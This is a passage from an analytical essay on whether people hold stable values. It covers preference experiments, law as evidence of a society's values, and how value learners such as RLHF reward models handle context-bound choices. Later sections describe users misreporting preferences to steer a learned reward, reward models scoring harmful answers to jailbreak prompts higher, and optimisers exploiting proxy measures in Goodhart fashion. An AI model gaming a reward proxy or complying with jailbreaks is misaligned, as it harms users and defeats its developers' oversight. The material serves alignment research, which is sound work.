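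Bayle and colleagues suspect that people correct slips they can easily see but miss violations of more complex rules, even when someone points them out. Two of the three sets of lotteries that tested for circular preferences contained an option plainly better than the others, so a violation there was probably carelessness. If they are right, revision mostly repairs lapses of attention and provides little evidence about whether people have settled values on harder matters. However, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball found that 596 students who reconsidered imaginary retirement investments became more consistent with almost every rule tested, so the effect is not confined to small gambles.

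### No rational agent inside

Economists who want policy to serve people's true preferences often define these as the preferences a person would have with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* that this definition treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that correcting the faults would reveal the agent's stable preferences.

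Their counterexample is a man called Joe who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria display. They imagine a second Joe who has no limits on his attention, memory or reasoning. This Joe may still feel more like cake when cake is in front of him. He has made no error in logic, and he can know perfectly well that the display affects him. Being a better reasoner does not help him work out which of the two desires is his real one.

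Nielsen and Rehbeck avoid part of this objection because they let people judge their own mistakes and do not assume that the rules are correct. But the rules require only that choices be consistent with each other. The participant who took black from three options and grey from two could restore consistency by taking either colour both times. Some further preference has to decide between these repairs, and if that preference was missing or depended on the display, the experiment created consistency that was not there before. A defender of the latent-variable view can reply that people do not pick a repair at random. To support this reply, researchers would have to show that people who make the same conflicting choices, and then see them in different layouts, tend to repair them in the same direction.

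### Simpler values or a planner

Two writers on AI have proposed mechanisms by which reflection could do more than make a mind's values consistent and give it a few broad aims. One mechanism, described in *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023), is learning to represent one's previous values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo compares this to science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. In his account, a person balances simplicity against conservatism, the wish to keep the values she has, much as a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data.

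Ngo's clearest example of systematizing values is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a single concern for welfare and is popular mainly with people who prize simplicity. The change can be drastic, as when someone who valued honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and begins to lie when lying is useful. Ngo calls the idea speculative and thinks people systematize their morals much more than, say, their tastes in food. One reader of the essay suggested that systematizing is largely a product of Western education. Another possibility raised in the discussion is that moral judgment develops like skill at chess, where an expert's rules acquire more and more exceptions. Reflection would then fit values more closely to context.

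Thane Ruthenis starts from shard theory, in which many context-triggered influences, called shards, compete to determine a person's plans. He tries to explain how an argument can change a person's conduct almost overnight. On shard theory, a new belief in utilitarianism should be too weak to override childhood habits. He therefore adds a planner, a part of the mind that reasons about the future and looks for plans that satisfy the shards as a whole. Many shards are only reactions, so the planner must first turn them into aims. When a person plays chess, for example, it turns a general liking for winning into the goal of checkmate. A fear of spiders could become the aim of avoiding spiders or the aim of getting rid of the fear. Rules from childhood could become duties or rough guides to making people happy.

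Ruthenis holds that the planner's own aim, to satisfy the shards, is the same in everyone and does not change with religious conversion or old age. This would reconcile the two views, since values would be fragments at one level and a single stable aim at another. A critic gave the example of a mind with a liking for cupcakes and a mechanism that pursues whatever the mind likes. The critic argued that it is somewhat wrong to say either that the mechanism "really" wants to satisfy any liking it is given or that it really wants cupcakes. Ruthenis answered that his claim was about the brain's machinery and is either true or false. That makes the proposal testable in principle, though he gives no evidence that the brain has such a part.

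### Two orders of reflection

Suppose Ruth begins with four judgments: it is right to tell friends hard truths, right to help the family whose house burnt down, acceptable to pad her mileage, and acceptable to ignore the malaria appeal. She will adopt a simple principle if it requires her to give up no more than one judgment she currently holds. This rule is a crude version of Ngo's balance.

In one life she thinks about deception first. The principle "deceive nobody" explains her candour and conflicts only with her padded claims, so she adopts it and files exact ones. Later she considers "help those who suffer, near or far", which conflicts only with her ignoring the charity's appeal. She adopts that too, and gives to it from her salary.

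In another version of the case, the charity's appeal comes first. She adopts "help those who suffer, near or far" and begins to send the charity the extra money from padding her mileage claims, which she comes to think is the right use for it. When she later considers "deceive nobody", she rejects it because she would have to give up two judgments, that padding is acceptable and that the padded money should buy mosquito nets.

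| Judgment | At first | Deception considered first | Giving considered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling friends hard truths | Right | Right | Right |
| Helping the burnt-out family | Right | Right | Right |
| Padding the mileage | Acceptable | Wrong | Right, because it pays for nets |
| Ignoring the malaria appeal | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong |

Both Ruths started from the same judgments and made no mistake by the standard they used. The result also depends on how reluctant Ruth is to give up judgments. If she were willing to give up two at a time, the second Ruth would accept "deceive nobody" and the two would end up with the same values.

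Ngo's account describes this case well because it gives no reason to expect reflection to lead to only one set of values. Simplicity and conservatism operate on whatever a person believes at the time, and her earlier conclusions change what she would have to give up. Her final values are systematic, but nobody could have predicted them from the four judgments without knowing the order in which she would consider them.

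The case is harder for Ruthenis. Both planners had the same aim, so he has to say either that one served the shards badly or that both served them equally well. The first answer requires a way to measure how satisfied a shard is. But Ruth's habit with the expense form is only a reaction to a form, and whether exact claims frustrate it depends on which aim her planner derives from it. Ruthenis says there are often several valid ways to turn a shard into a value. If both planners served the shards equally well, the stable aim does not settle whether Ruth should pad her claims. An aim that is identical in everyone also has zero entropy, so it cannot be the latent variable that explains why Ruth's priorities differ from her colleague's.

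A commenter on Ngo's essay, probably Ruthenis, later proposed a simpler account. People save effort by translating their concerns into more abstract terms, so that "I like Bob and Alice" becomes "I like people", but the original concerns should still be the ones that count. On this account, the second Ruth has let an abstraction replace her original concerns, and she could correct this by returning to them. Ngo replied that new abstractions change how people see the things beneath them, as Darwin's theory changed what biologists meant by an animal being well fitted to its environment. Similarly, once Ruth has thought of the mileage money in terms of mosquito nets, she can't easily go back to seeing it as a harmless perk.

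An experimenter could test how often this happens by randomly assigning groups to consider the same moral problems in different orders, then showing each group the others' reasoning. The judgments on which the groups then agreed would be the best candidates for values that people had discovered through reflection. For Ruth, these would be candour with friends, help for the family and, eventually, concern for people she will never meet, while her view of the mileage would depend on which problem she considered first.

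## Laws and institutions as evidence of a society's values

Whether Ruth came to think it wrong to pad her mileage depended on which problem she considered first. Legislators and judges decided the question for everyone long ago by treating false claims as fraud. If a rule like that records what her society values, law would be very useful evidence, because it is written down and precise, and it covers most of life.

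### The mirror thesis

In *A general jurisprudence of law and society*, the legal theorist Brian Tamanaha (2001) uses the term "mirror thesis" for the view that law reflects a society's customs and morals. This view is usually paired with the claim that law maintains social order. Tamanaha traces the thesis through Western legal and social theory, then argues against it. *A Post-Westphalian Conception of Law*, a review essay on the book, rightly discusses the two claims separately, since a conquering army can keep order with laws that do not reflect the conquered people's values. Tamanaha had worked as a government lawyer in Micronesia, where much of the law came from the United States.

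A legal code is evidence of a people's values only if those values influenced its contents, as a patient's temperature influences the reading on a thermometer. The same text could also result from lawmakers copying it or organised interests bargaining over it. The influence could even run the other way, with people coming to value what the law has long required.

### Borrowed laws

The legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that most change in most legal systems comes from borrowing. Medieval Europeans revived Roman law centuries after the western empire fell, in societies very unlike Rome. Courts in South Africa and Sri Lanka still apply private law that Dutch jurists built on Roman texts. Watson thought lawyers borrow largely because a respected model is available, so a rule can outlast the society that produced it and succeed in another.

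In 1998 the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio López-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny sorted 49 countries by whether their commercial law came from English common law or from the French, German or Scandinavian civil codes. The countries with English law protected shareholders best and those with French law worst. Most of these countries had not chosen between English and French law. Napoleon's armies took the French code to much of Europe, and the European empires took their own laws overseas. The level of shareholder protection in Senegal therefore reflects which empire ruled the country more than what the Senegalese think of shareholders.

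Criminal law spread in the same way. Thomas Macaulay led the drafting of a penal code for British India in the 1830s, and it became law in 1860. Colonial officials used it, or close copies of it, elsewhere in Asia. As a result, the codes of India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Myanmar and Malaysia all came to punish "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" in a section numbered 377.

Someone who compared these codes without knowing their history would find what looks like a natural latent. Any one code is enough to predict almost everything in the others (redundancy), and once the researcher knows Macaulay's text, one copy adds little information about another (mediation). But the latent variable is the text, not a shared moral conviction. The section number is evidence of copying, since a shared conviction could not have led five countries to number the same offence 377. When Parliament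 legalised sex between men in England and Wales in 1967, the copies in Asia did not change.

Copying also makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose ten countries ban an act, and a country is 80% likely to ban it if its people condemn it and 40% likely if they do not (both figures are invented). If the ten decided independently, each ban doubles the odds that people in these countries generally condemn the act, and ten bans multiply the odds by 1,024. If nine countries copied the tenth, the ten bans only double the odds. If a foreign government wrote all ten, the bans don't change the odds.

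People can still share the values in a law borrowed from abroad. American officials drafted most of Japan's 1946 constitution, but the legal scholar David Law found from old opinion polls that it closely matched the values of the Japanese public, though not those of the ruling elite. The polls are evidence of those values independent of the constitution itself. A society's choice among foreign models, and the provisions it later removes, can also be evidence of its values.

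### Ancient codes and modern judgments

To rule out copying, researchers need people and laws with no history in common. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and the legal scholar Carlton Patrick explain in *Hammurabi in the genome* that earlier studies took both lay judgments and legal punishments from modern mass societies, so agreement between them might only show that participants knew their own culture. In *The Origins of Criminal Law* (2020), they therefore used offences from the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code nearly 4,000 years old, and from the Tang Code of seventh-century China.

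Participants in different countries judged how serious various offences from ancient laws were. According to the University of Central Florida's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*, the more serious they thought an offence, the heavier the punishment the ancient lawmakers had set. Hardly any of them can have known that Eshnunna's lawmakers set a fine of 60 shekels of silver for biting off a man's nose and 10 for slapping his face, but most people would judge the bite more serious.

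Modern participants generally agreed with the Tang lawmakers, but they differed over a master who killed a slave. Under the Tang Code, someone who beat another person to death in a brawl faced strangulation or a fine of 120 *chin* of copper, while a master who killed a slave who had done nothing wrong faced a year of penal servitude or a fine of 20 *chin*. The Conversation's *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature* reports that modern participants considered killing the slave a very serious offence. They shared the lawmakers' view that killing is grave, but not the view that a slave's death matters less.

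*Ancient laws and modern minds agree on what body parts matter most* (Wee, Sznycer and Krems, 2025) compares the sums that five sets of laws assign to injuries with the judgments of 614 people in the United States and India. The laws were those of King Æthelberht of Kent (about 600), the medieval law of the Swedish island of Gotland, and modern workers' compensation rules from the United States, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Lawmakers and lay people ranked body parts in a similar order. This is good evidence of a shared judgment, but perhaps not of a shared value. People know from using their hands that a thumb is more useful than a little finger, so two peoples with quite different priorities could still agree about compensation.

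People alive today also largely agree on how to rank crimes. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment each deserved. Agreement was 0.95 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). They conclude that people share intuitions about physical aggression, taking things without consent and deception in transactions across demographic groups and cultures.

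A figure that high depends partly on the range of crimes. Suppose people rate seriousness on a ten-point scale, the crimes' average ratings have a standard deviation of 3, and each person departs from the average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.7. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of

3² / (3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.95.

If the list contains only crimes of similar gravity, with averages that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.34 even though the people are the same. The same caution applies to the ancient codes, whose offences range from slaps to killings. Experiments have also found that people agree much more about how to rank crimes than about how severely to punish them.

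Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) accept in *A Core of Agreement* that much of the psychology behind judgments of wrongdoing is universal, but argue that the judgments vary significantly between cultural groups. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban concede in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* that their earlier language was not careful enough. Both sides accept that people disagree over whether some conduct should be a crime at all. Robinson still maintains in *Criminal Law's Core Principles* that the core principles are already in place when lawmakers write the law, and that lawmakers can only add detail.

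Many disputes, however, are about the details. "Deception in transactions" is on the shared list, and Ruth would agree that it is wrong, but she doesn't think rounding up her mileage is deception. The Tang lawmakers no doubt condemned killing, but disagreed with modern readers about slaves. The evidence for a shared core is good but limited, because people can rank plain cases the same way and still differ over most of the cases that reach a court.

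### Constitutions and public opinion

Of all laws and institutions, constitutions ought to reflect a society's values best, since many of them begin in the name of the people. In *Unpopular Constitutionalism*, Mila Versteeg tested this by matching twelve constitutional rights with questions in value surveys, using nearly half a million responses from 90 countries between 1981 and 2010. For example, she matched the right to strike with whether people would ever join a legal strike, and the right to a healthy environment with whether they would pay higher taxes to prevent pollution.

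For most rights, Versteeg found no connection between public opinion and constitutional protection. Morocco's constitution included a right to strike, although only 4% of Moroccans said they might ever join a strike. South Africa's 1996 constitution banned discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation when 88% of South Africans called homosexuality unacceptable, while the Netherlands, where far fewer people objected, had no such clause. After Versteeg controlled for wealth, democracy, region, legal tradition and constitution length, public opinion predicted only one of the twelve rights, the protection of the unborn, and only at the 10% significance level. Even if no relationship existed, twelve independent tests would produce at least one such result 72% of the time.

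Legal tradition was a better predictor. Countries with English common law were less likely to include eight of the twelve rights, among them the rights to work, to rest and to strike. La Porta and his colleagues would expect this pattern.

Versteeg also scored each constitution by how well its choice of rights matched citizens' values. An included right scores the share of people who value it, an omitted right scores the share who do not, and the constitution's score is the average across rights. In 2010, scores ranged from 32% in Singapore to 76% in Ethiopia. Deciding whether to include each right by coin toss would give an average score of 50% whatever citizens valued, because a right valued by a share *p* of them would be equally likely to score *p* or 1 − *p*. The 44% of countries that scored below 51% therefore did about as well as chance or worse.

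Versteeg's measures are rough. A German who refuses a new pollution tax may value the environment but think he already pays enough. Nearly 100% of Britons appear willing to strike, which is hard to believe of any country. Translations that shift the average answer, a known fault of national value surveys, add noise and make a real link between opinion and constitutional rights harder to see. Someone who values leisure may also not want a constitutional right to it, although most of the thousand or so people she surveyed in eleven countries did want their constitution to reflect their values. These faults could hide a modest link, but probably not the close one that the mirror thesis predicts.

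Versteeg's explanation is that drafters prefer universal rights and ready-made models. David Law and Versteeg (2011), in *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism*, found that constitutions contain more and more rights, and that a growing number of them are generic. Two constitutions may therefore agree because their drafters worked from the same international list.

A constitution's text may not describe the government's conduct either. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) compared the number of rights on paper with a measure of how well governments respect them, for up to 198 countries from 1946 to 2018. Countries at the 90th percentile for rights on paper scored about half a standard deviation worse in practice than those at the 10th. Among 96 new constitutions, respect for rights worsened more after countries adopted those with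 the longest lists of rights. Chilton and Versteeg suspect that long lists let rulers violate one right in the name of another, as Vladimir Putin's government did when it cited the protection of children and the family to justify restricting free speech. They acknowledge that they cannot prove the long lists are the cause.

Researchers surveyed more than 4,000 Chileans shortly before the 2022 referendum on a draft constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights. Most respondents intended to reject the draft, as Chile then did, but still thought that more rights are better. Because voters must accept or reject a constitution as a whole, the result reveals little about their support for any single value in it.

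### Statutes as bargains

Packages matter even more in ordinary legislation. Suppose a parliament has three members, one for each district. Under a tariff on wool, district A would gain 3 and B and C would lose 2 each. Under a tariff on sugar, B would gain 3 and A and C would lose 2 each. Either tariff alone would fail by two votes to one. If A and B agree to vote for both, the tariffs pass. A and B each gain 1 overall, C loses 4, and the country as a whole loses 2. The statute reflects a trade, and a majority opposes each tariff in it. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described the American Smoot–Hawley tariff of 1930 as the result of this kind of dealing on a vast scale.

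The economist Mancur Olson explained why some groups win favourable laws and others do not. If a tariff costs each of a million shoppers £2 a year, shoppers have little reason to organise against it, while ten producers who each gain £200,000 have a strong reason to lobby for it. The economist George Stigler argued that industries often capture the regulators who are supposed to control them.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined whose preferences American policy follows. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy. For each change, they estimated what share of people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles supported it, recorded which interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Average citizens' support predicted policy when it was the only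 variable in the model (a coefficient of 0.64). When the model included all three groups, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups.

Policy can therefore match what average citizens want without responding to them. The preferences of average and affluent people correlated at 0.78, so a law that follows affluent preferences will usually please average citizens too. In that case, the agreement between law and majority opinion is spurious, much like the agreement between copied legal codes.

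Bashir (2015) disputes the finding. In the 185 cases where middle-income and affluent Americans were on opposite sides, the middle-income group got its way 47% of the time. He also ran simulations suggesting that the method would often show almost no influence for average citizens when they actually had a good deal. But his program discarded about 95% of the data sets it generated, and those it kept had unusually weak links between average opinion and policy. Without that filter, and without rounding outcomes to yes or no, which also shrank the coefficients, the program produces the misleading result less than 1% of the time.

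The simulations are therefore a weak objection, but the 47% matters. Part of it may come from the advantage of the status quo, which middle-income people favoured more often in these disagreements. Either way, the full model explains only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes, and 23% of proposals became policy when neither income group favoured them, so statutes are a noisy guide even to the preferences of influential people. Gilens and Page also point out that they measured opinions on policies and could not easily imagine how to measure people's underlying values.

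Votes can produce incoherent law even if nobody bargains. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied cases like one in which three legislators vote on whether to raise spending, raise taxes and balance the budget, where balance requires both increases or neither.

| Legislator | Raise spending? | Raise taxes? | Balance the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
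| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes |

Each legislator is consistent, yet the majority's three decisions cannot all be carried out. The context-bound view predicts a legal code that looks like a set of unrelated responses, but legislators who each have a perfectly unified set of values can also write such a code.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Copying, bargaining and shared values leave different traces, and a researcher can look for several of them.

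| What to check | Copying | Bargaining | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary details, such as numbering and odd exceptions | Match the source text | Favour organised groups | Vary from country to country |
| Codes from societies that had no contact | Agree no more than by chance | Agree where similar groups hold power | Agree on what people in both condemn |
| Opinion shifts while the balance of interests stays the same | Text stays the same | Text stays the same | Text changes, perhaps slowly |

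The ranking of serious crimes does well on the second check. Constitutional rights look mostly copied. The Tang rule on slaves could have been a bargain in which slaves had no part, or it could have reflected what free people at the time actually valued. We would need evidence of what ordinary free people thought of the rule to tell which.

The most useful cases may be legal codes that a country borrowed and was later free to amend. A researcher could survey opinion in a newly independent country, predict which inherited provisions its legislature will repeal, and later check the predictions. If opinion predicted the repeals better than the interests of organised groups did, the surviving provisions would be reasonable evidence of shared values. Survival alone is weaker evidence, because a legislature may keep an old provision that the police no longer enforce.

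### One law, several reasons

Even a law that people support sincerely may not reveal why they support it. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. One supporter may think people have a duty to God's creation, another may want to keep plants and insects that could yield medicines, and a third may enjoy seeing wild animals.

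Suppose a developer offers to store a rare beetle's DNA in a freezer and build on the only meadow where it lives. Of the statute's three supporters, the first will not accept, the second may well accept, and the third may not care, since nobody visits the meadow for its beetles. Their shared support for the statute is not enough to predict how they will divide over this offer.

Sunstein thinks agreements of this kind are a strength of legal systems, because they let people with deep differences live under the same rules. They also limit how much someone can infer about values from a law. On the latent-variable view, the statute should help to recover the values behind it, but here the three supporters have three different sets of values, and all they certainly share is support for the statute.

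### When laws change values

The mirror thesis also assumes that values come before laws. Tamanaha's *A Realistic Theory of Law* describes the influence between law and society as "bidirectional in cause and effect". If people come to value what the law has long demanded, a match between law and opinion does not show that the opinion produced the law.

Merely telling people about the law seems to change little. *Popular Support for Constitutional Rights Violations* reports two survey experiments, one about torture in the United States, in which people who learned that a policy violated the constitution supported it as much as others did. In *Support for Constitutional Rights During Crisis*, Chilton, Cope and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on pandemic restrictions in several countries and concluded that constitutional considerations may do little to create public pressure. In China,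 telling people that experts considered some of the policies unconstitutional increased support for them.

Living under a law for years is a much stronger treatment than reading a sentence about one. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) found that prejudice against gay people in American states fell about twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage on its own as it had before. In states where the Supreme Court's 2015 decision imposed the change, prejudice rose. The states that acted first may have been changing anyway, so the comparison does not isolate the law's effect, but the rise elsewhere suggests that a law can also move opinion in the opposite direction.

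Germany offers a cleaner test, because Soviet and Western occupation divided a single country. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification East Germans were considerably more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people. They attributed much of the gap to life under communism and estimated that it would take 20 to 40 years to close. In 1990, East German law and opinion would have matched fairly well on this point, and an observer might have concluded that the people's values had shaped the welfare system.

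## What a value learner extracts from context-bound choices

A value learner is an algorithm that infers what people value from their choices, judgments or words. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same question, asks which is better, and uses their choices to train a model that scores any answer a chatbot might give. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The model usually gives an answer the same score whoever is choosing and whatever the occasion, which makes sense on the latent-variable view. If people's choices depend on context, the model still scores every answer, but the scores need another interpretation.

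### One score per option

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a person who is offered A and B picks A with probability

exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)),

where u_A and u_B are the options' scores. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The algorithm looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

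Suppose Ruth is testing an assistant that drafts replies when someone asks what she thinks of their work. Draft A is candid, draft B is vague and draft C changes the subject. In 60% of the tests she is replying to a friend, and in 40% to her manager. The table gives invented figures for how much each draft is worth to her.

| Draft | To a friend (60%) | To her manager (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
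| A, candid | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B, vague | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C, changes the subject | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The algorithm receives the drafts and Ruth's choices, but not the name of the recipient. The name is hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. They prove that, with unlimited choices spread evenly over all pairs, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters place them above the others.

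Ruth picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C every time. Adding up each draft's shares gives 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. The assistant therefore learns to write vague replies to everyone, although the candid draft is best in most of the tests and best on average. (B and C have the same totals as their averages in the table only by coincidence.)

The theorem holds because, at the best fit, each draft's predicted total equals its actual total. If A's predicted total were too low, raising A's score would make Ruth's choices more probable. A draft with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, so the scores rank the drafts in the same order as their actual totals. In this example, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.3 for B and −1.2 for C, and the model gets every pair wrong.

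| Pair | Ruth's choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Ruth ranks the options A, B, C when she replies to friends and B, C, A when she replies to her manager. The algorithm learns the ranking B, A, C, which she holds in neither context.

The ranking also depends on which drafts the developer included. Without C, the candid draft would win by 60% to 40%, even though C is never Ruth's first choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how the system works have a reason to misreport their preferences. If Ruth claimed to prefer C to B whenever she was replying to a friend, the totals would be 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the assistant would become candid.

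The problem is not specific to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the candid draft were worth only 1.1 to Ruth when she replies to a friend, instead of 10. She would make the same choices, but the draft's average value would be 0.66, and B would be best on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover average values from comparisons when context is hidden, because comparisons do not show how much someone cares. Numerical ratings could in principle reveal this, but the gambling experiments showed that people's prices and choices can favor different options.

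If the hidden context affects every option with the same kind of random noise, the learned order of the options generally matches the order of their average values. Ruth's case is different because the recipient changes the value of candour by 10 and the value of the other drafts by 1.

The hidden context can also be the person who is choosing. The same paper gives the example of an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money. A Borda count underweights strong minority preferences like these. That harms poorer students, but it is a useful safeguard when a small group feels strongly about something harmful.

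### Separating values from mistakes

An observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation would still not know what that person values, because conduct also depends on how well people pursue their values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent this second factor as a planner, a rule that turns any set of values into conduct. They prove that any conduct is compatible with any values, given a suitable planner.

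| What Ruth values | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Honesty everywhere | Well with friends, but she gives in to temptation over mileage |
| Doing exactly what she does in each situation | Perfectly |
| Doing anything except what she does | She always picks what she values least |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |

All four make the same predictions about every situation, so watching her for longer would not help.

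Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and conclude that choosing the simplest would favour the wrong accounts. Any account has to reproduce Ruth's conduct, so none can be much shorter than a description of that conduct. The last three accounts add almost nothing to that description. The first is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her acts are lapses and how strongly each temptation affects her. Reversing an account also adds little length, since a program for "Ruth values honesty and pursues it fairly well" needs only a few extra instructions to become "Ruth hates honesty and is fairly bad at avoiding it".

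The claim that the sensible account is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and within one person over time, so any particular judgment of Ruth's rationality contains information that her conduct does not. The rest of the argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages.

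Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. He could have a fixed liking and a planner that the display disturbs, which suits the latent-variable view. Or his liking could depend on the display and he could pursue it without error, which suits the context-bound view. Both accounts predict the same choices. An observer can find out how many rules it takes to predict Joe's choices well, but cannot tell from the choices alone whether a rule describes one of his values or one of his mistakes.

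A value learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People must already be making such assumptions, since Ruth's friends can often agree that she has let herself down. A value learner could assume that an act someone regrets is a lapse. It could also assume that people's corrections of their own choices reveal their values better than the original choices did. Nielsen and Rehbeck identified mistakes this way.

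Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. People would then act from habit because planning takes effort, and a choice made after long thought would be better evidence of what they value than a hasty one. This makes the third account of Ruth very unlikely, because someone who always found the worst option would have to think as hard as someone who always found the best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that the assumption may solve the problem. But if Ruth has thought carefully about her mileage and still pads it, the algorithm would count the extra money among her values, while a friend might say she has talked herself into something she knows is wrong.

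### Goodhart's law without true values

A developer who had settled on some scores would face another difficulty when training a system to maximise them. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimises it. For example, trainers who reward dolphins for every piece of litter they collect teach them to tear the litter into smaller pieces. AI safety researchers usually apply the law to values by assuming that people have true values, which the learner approximates. They argue that however good the approximation is in familiar conditions, a powerful system that maximises it will seek out unusual conditions in which it differs from people's true values.

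Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last in a series of essays, builds on his view that more than one model of a person can be acceptable. If so, people have no true values to compare an approximation with. He keeps the ordinary version of Goodhart's law for the dolphins, because their trainers were wrong about what the reward would produce and could fix the problem by inspecting the whole pool. For human values, he restates the law as a claim about models that agree in everyday life and diverge in extreme conditions.

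Suppose Ruth's economist measures how much she values her friends by the time and money she spends on them, and her sister measures it by how happy Ruth is when they do well. In an ordinary year the two models would rank nearly all of Ruth's options in the same order. A powerful system that maximised the economist's measure might make her friends helpless, so that they needed her every evening, which would be a disaster by her sister's measure. The usual version of Goodhart's law would require us to decide which measure is closer to Ruth's true values. In Steiner's version, the system has gone wrong because it settled a disagreement between models in a way that Ruth would object to. He says a system can also go wrong by modelling people as they would not want to be modelled, or by changing the world so much that describing people in terms of preferences no longer makes sense.

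The obvious objection is that there would then be no fact about whether a system is aligned. A company accused of building a misaligned system could reply that the system is aligned with people's values according to some other model. Steiner's answer relies on meta-preferences, people's preferences about how others should model them and resolve their conflicting wishes. But a system must infer these too, and it may use the same method. If it inferred Ruth's wishes from her spending, it could infer her meta-preferences from her spending too, and conclude that she approves of being modeled this way. Steiner admits that his proposal is self-referential and considers this acceptable, but that seems too relaxed when the method of inference is itself in dispute.

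A better reply is that all reasonable models agree on a good deal. Any model that predicts Ruth's behaviour well will include that she does not want her friends harmed, so a system that harms them is misaligned whichever model we use. Steiner says the aim is to land in the "fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". On this account, a system can in fact miss the blob altogether, but there may be no fact about which point inside it is best. There might then be no correct answer to whether Ruth's assistant should round up her mileage. Someone would also have to say which models are reasonable, and that requires normative assumptions again.

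Dropping the assumption that people have true values does not make the problem easier. Optimisation can fail even when there is a correct target, as Goodhart's law describes, and without one a designer also has to decide what counts as failure. Steiner advises caution about pushing the world into unfamiliar conditions, but one reader pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner does not claim to have a solution and lists how to elicit meta-preferences among the unsolved problems.

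### Designs that keep the context

The simplest way to improve Ruth's assistant is to tell it who will receive each reply. It could then learn separate scores for her friends and her manager, and it would write candid replies to her friends and vague ones to her manager. On average these replies would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 to her, compared with 6 if it were always candid and 1.4 if always vague.

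The difficulty is deciding which details to include. Twenty yes/no details about a situation produce more than a million combinations, and Ruth will never meet most of them. An algorithm that scored each combination separately would also reach the second account of her above, on which she values exactly what she does, including her lapses. The 2026 Context-Value-Action model of language model agents, described earlier, avoids this by letting context change only how active each of Schwartz's ten values is. The model is compact, but its designers have to decide in advance that ten values are enough.

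A second approach captures the variation that context causes without identifying the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of possible scores to each option instead of a single number, so an option that people judge very differently on different occasions gets a wide distribution. They tested this on a public data set in which some people had compared chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The training data did not record which standard each person had used. The researchers then gave the scoring models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

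| Scoring model | Choices used in training | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with people about which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the researchers used it cautiously, judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its possible scores. This roughly halved the rate of harmful preferences compared with a single score, and the model remained almost as good at judging helpfulness. The method also detected the hidden context, since the answers explained only 41% of the variation in scores when the researchers combined the two sets of choices, compared with 63% and 53% when they used each set separately.

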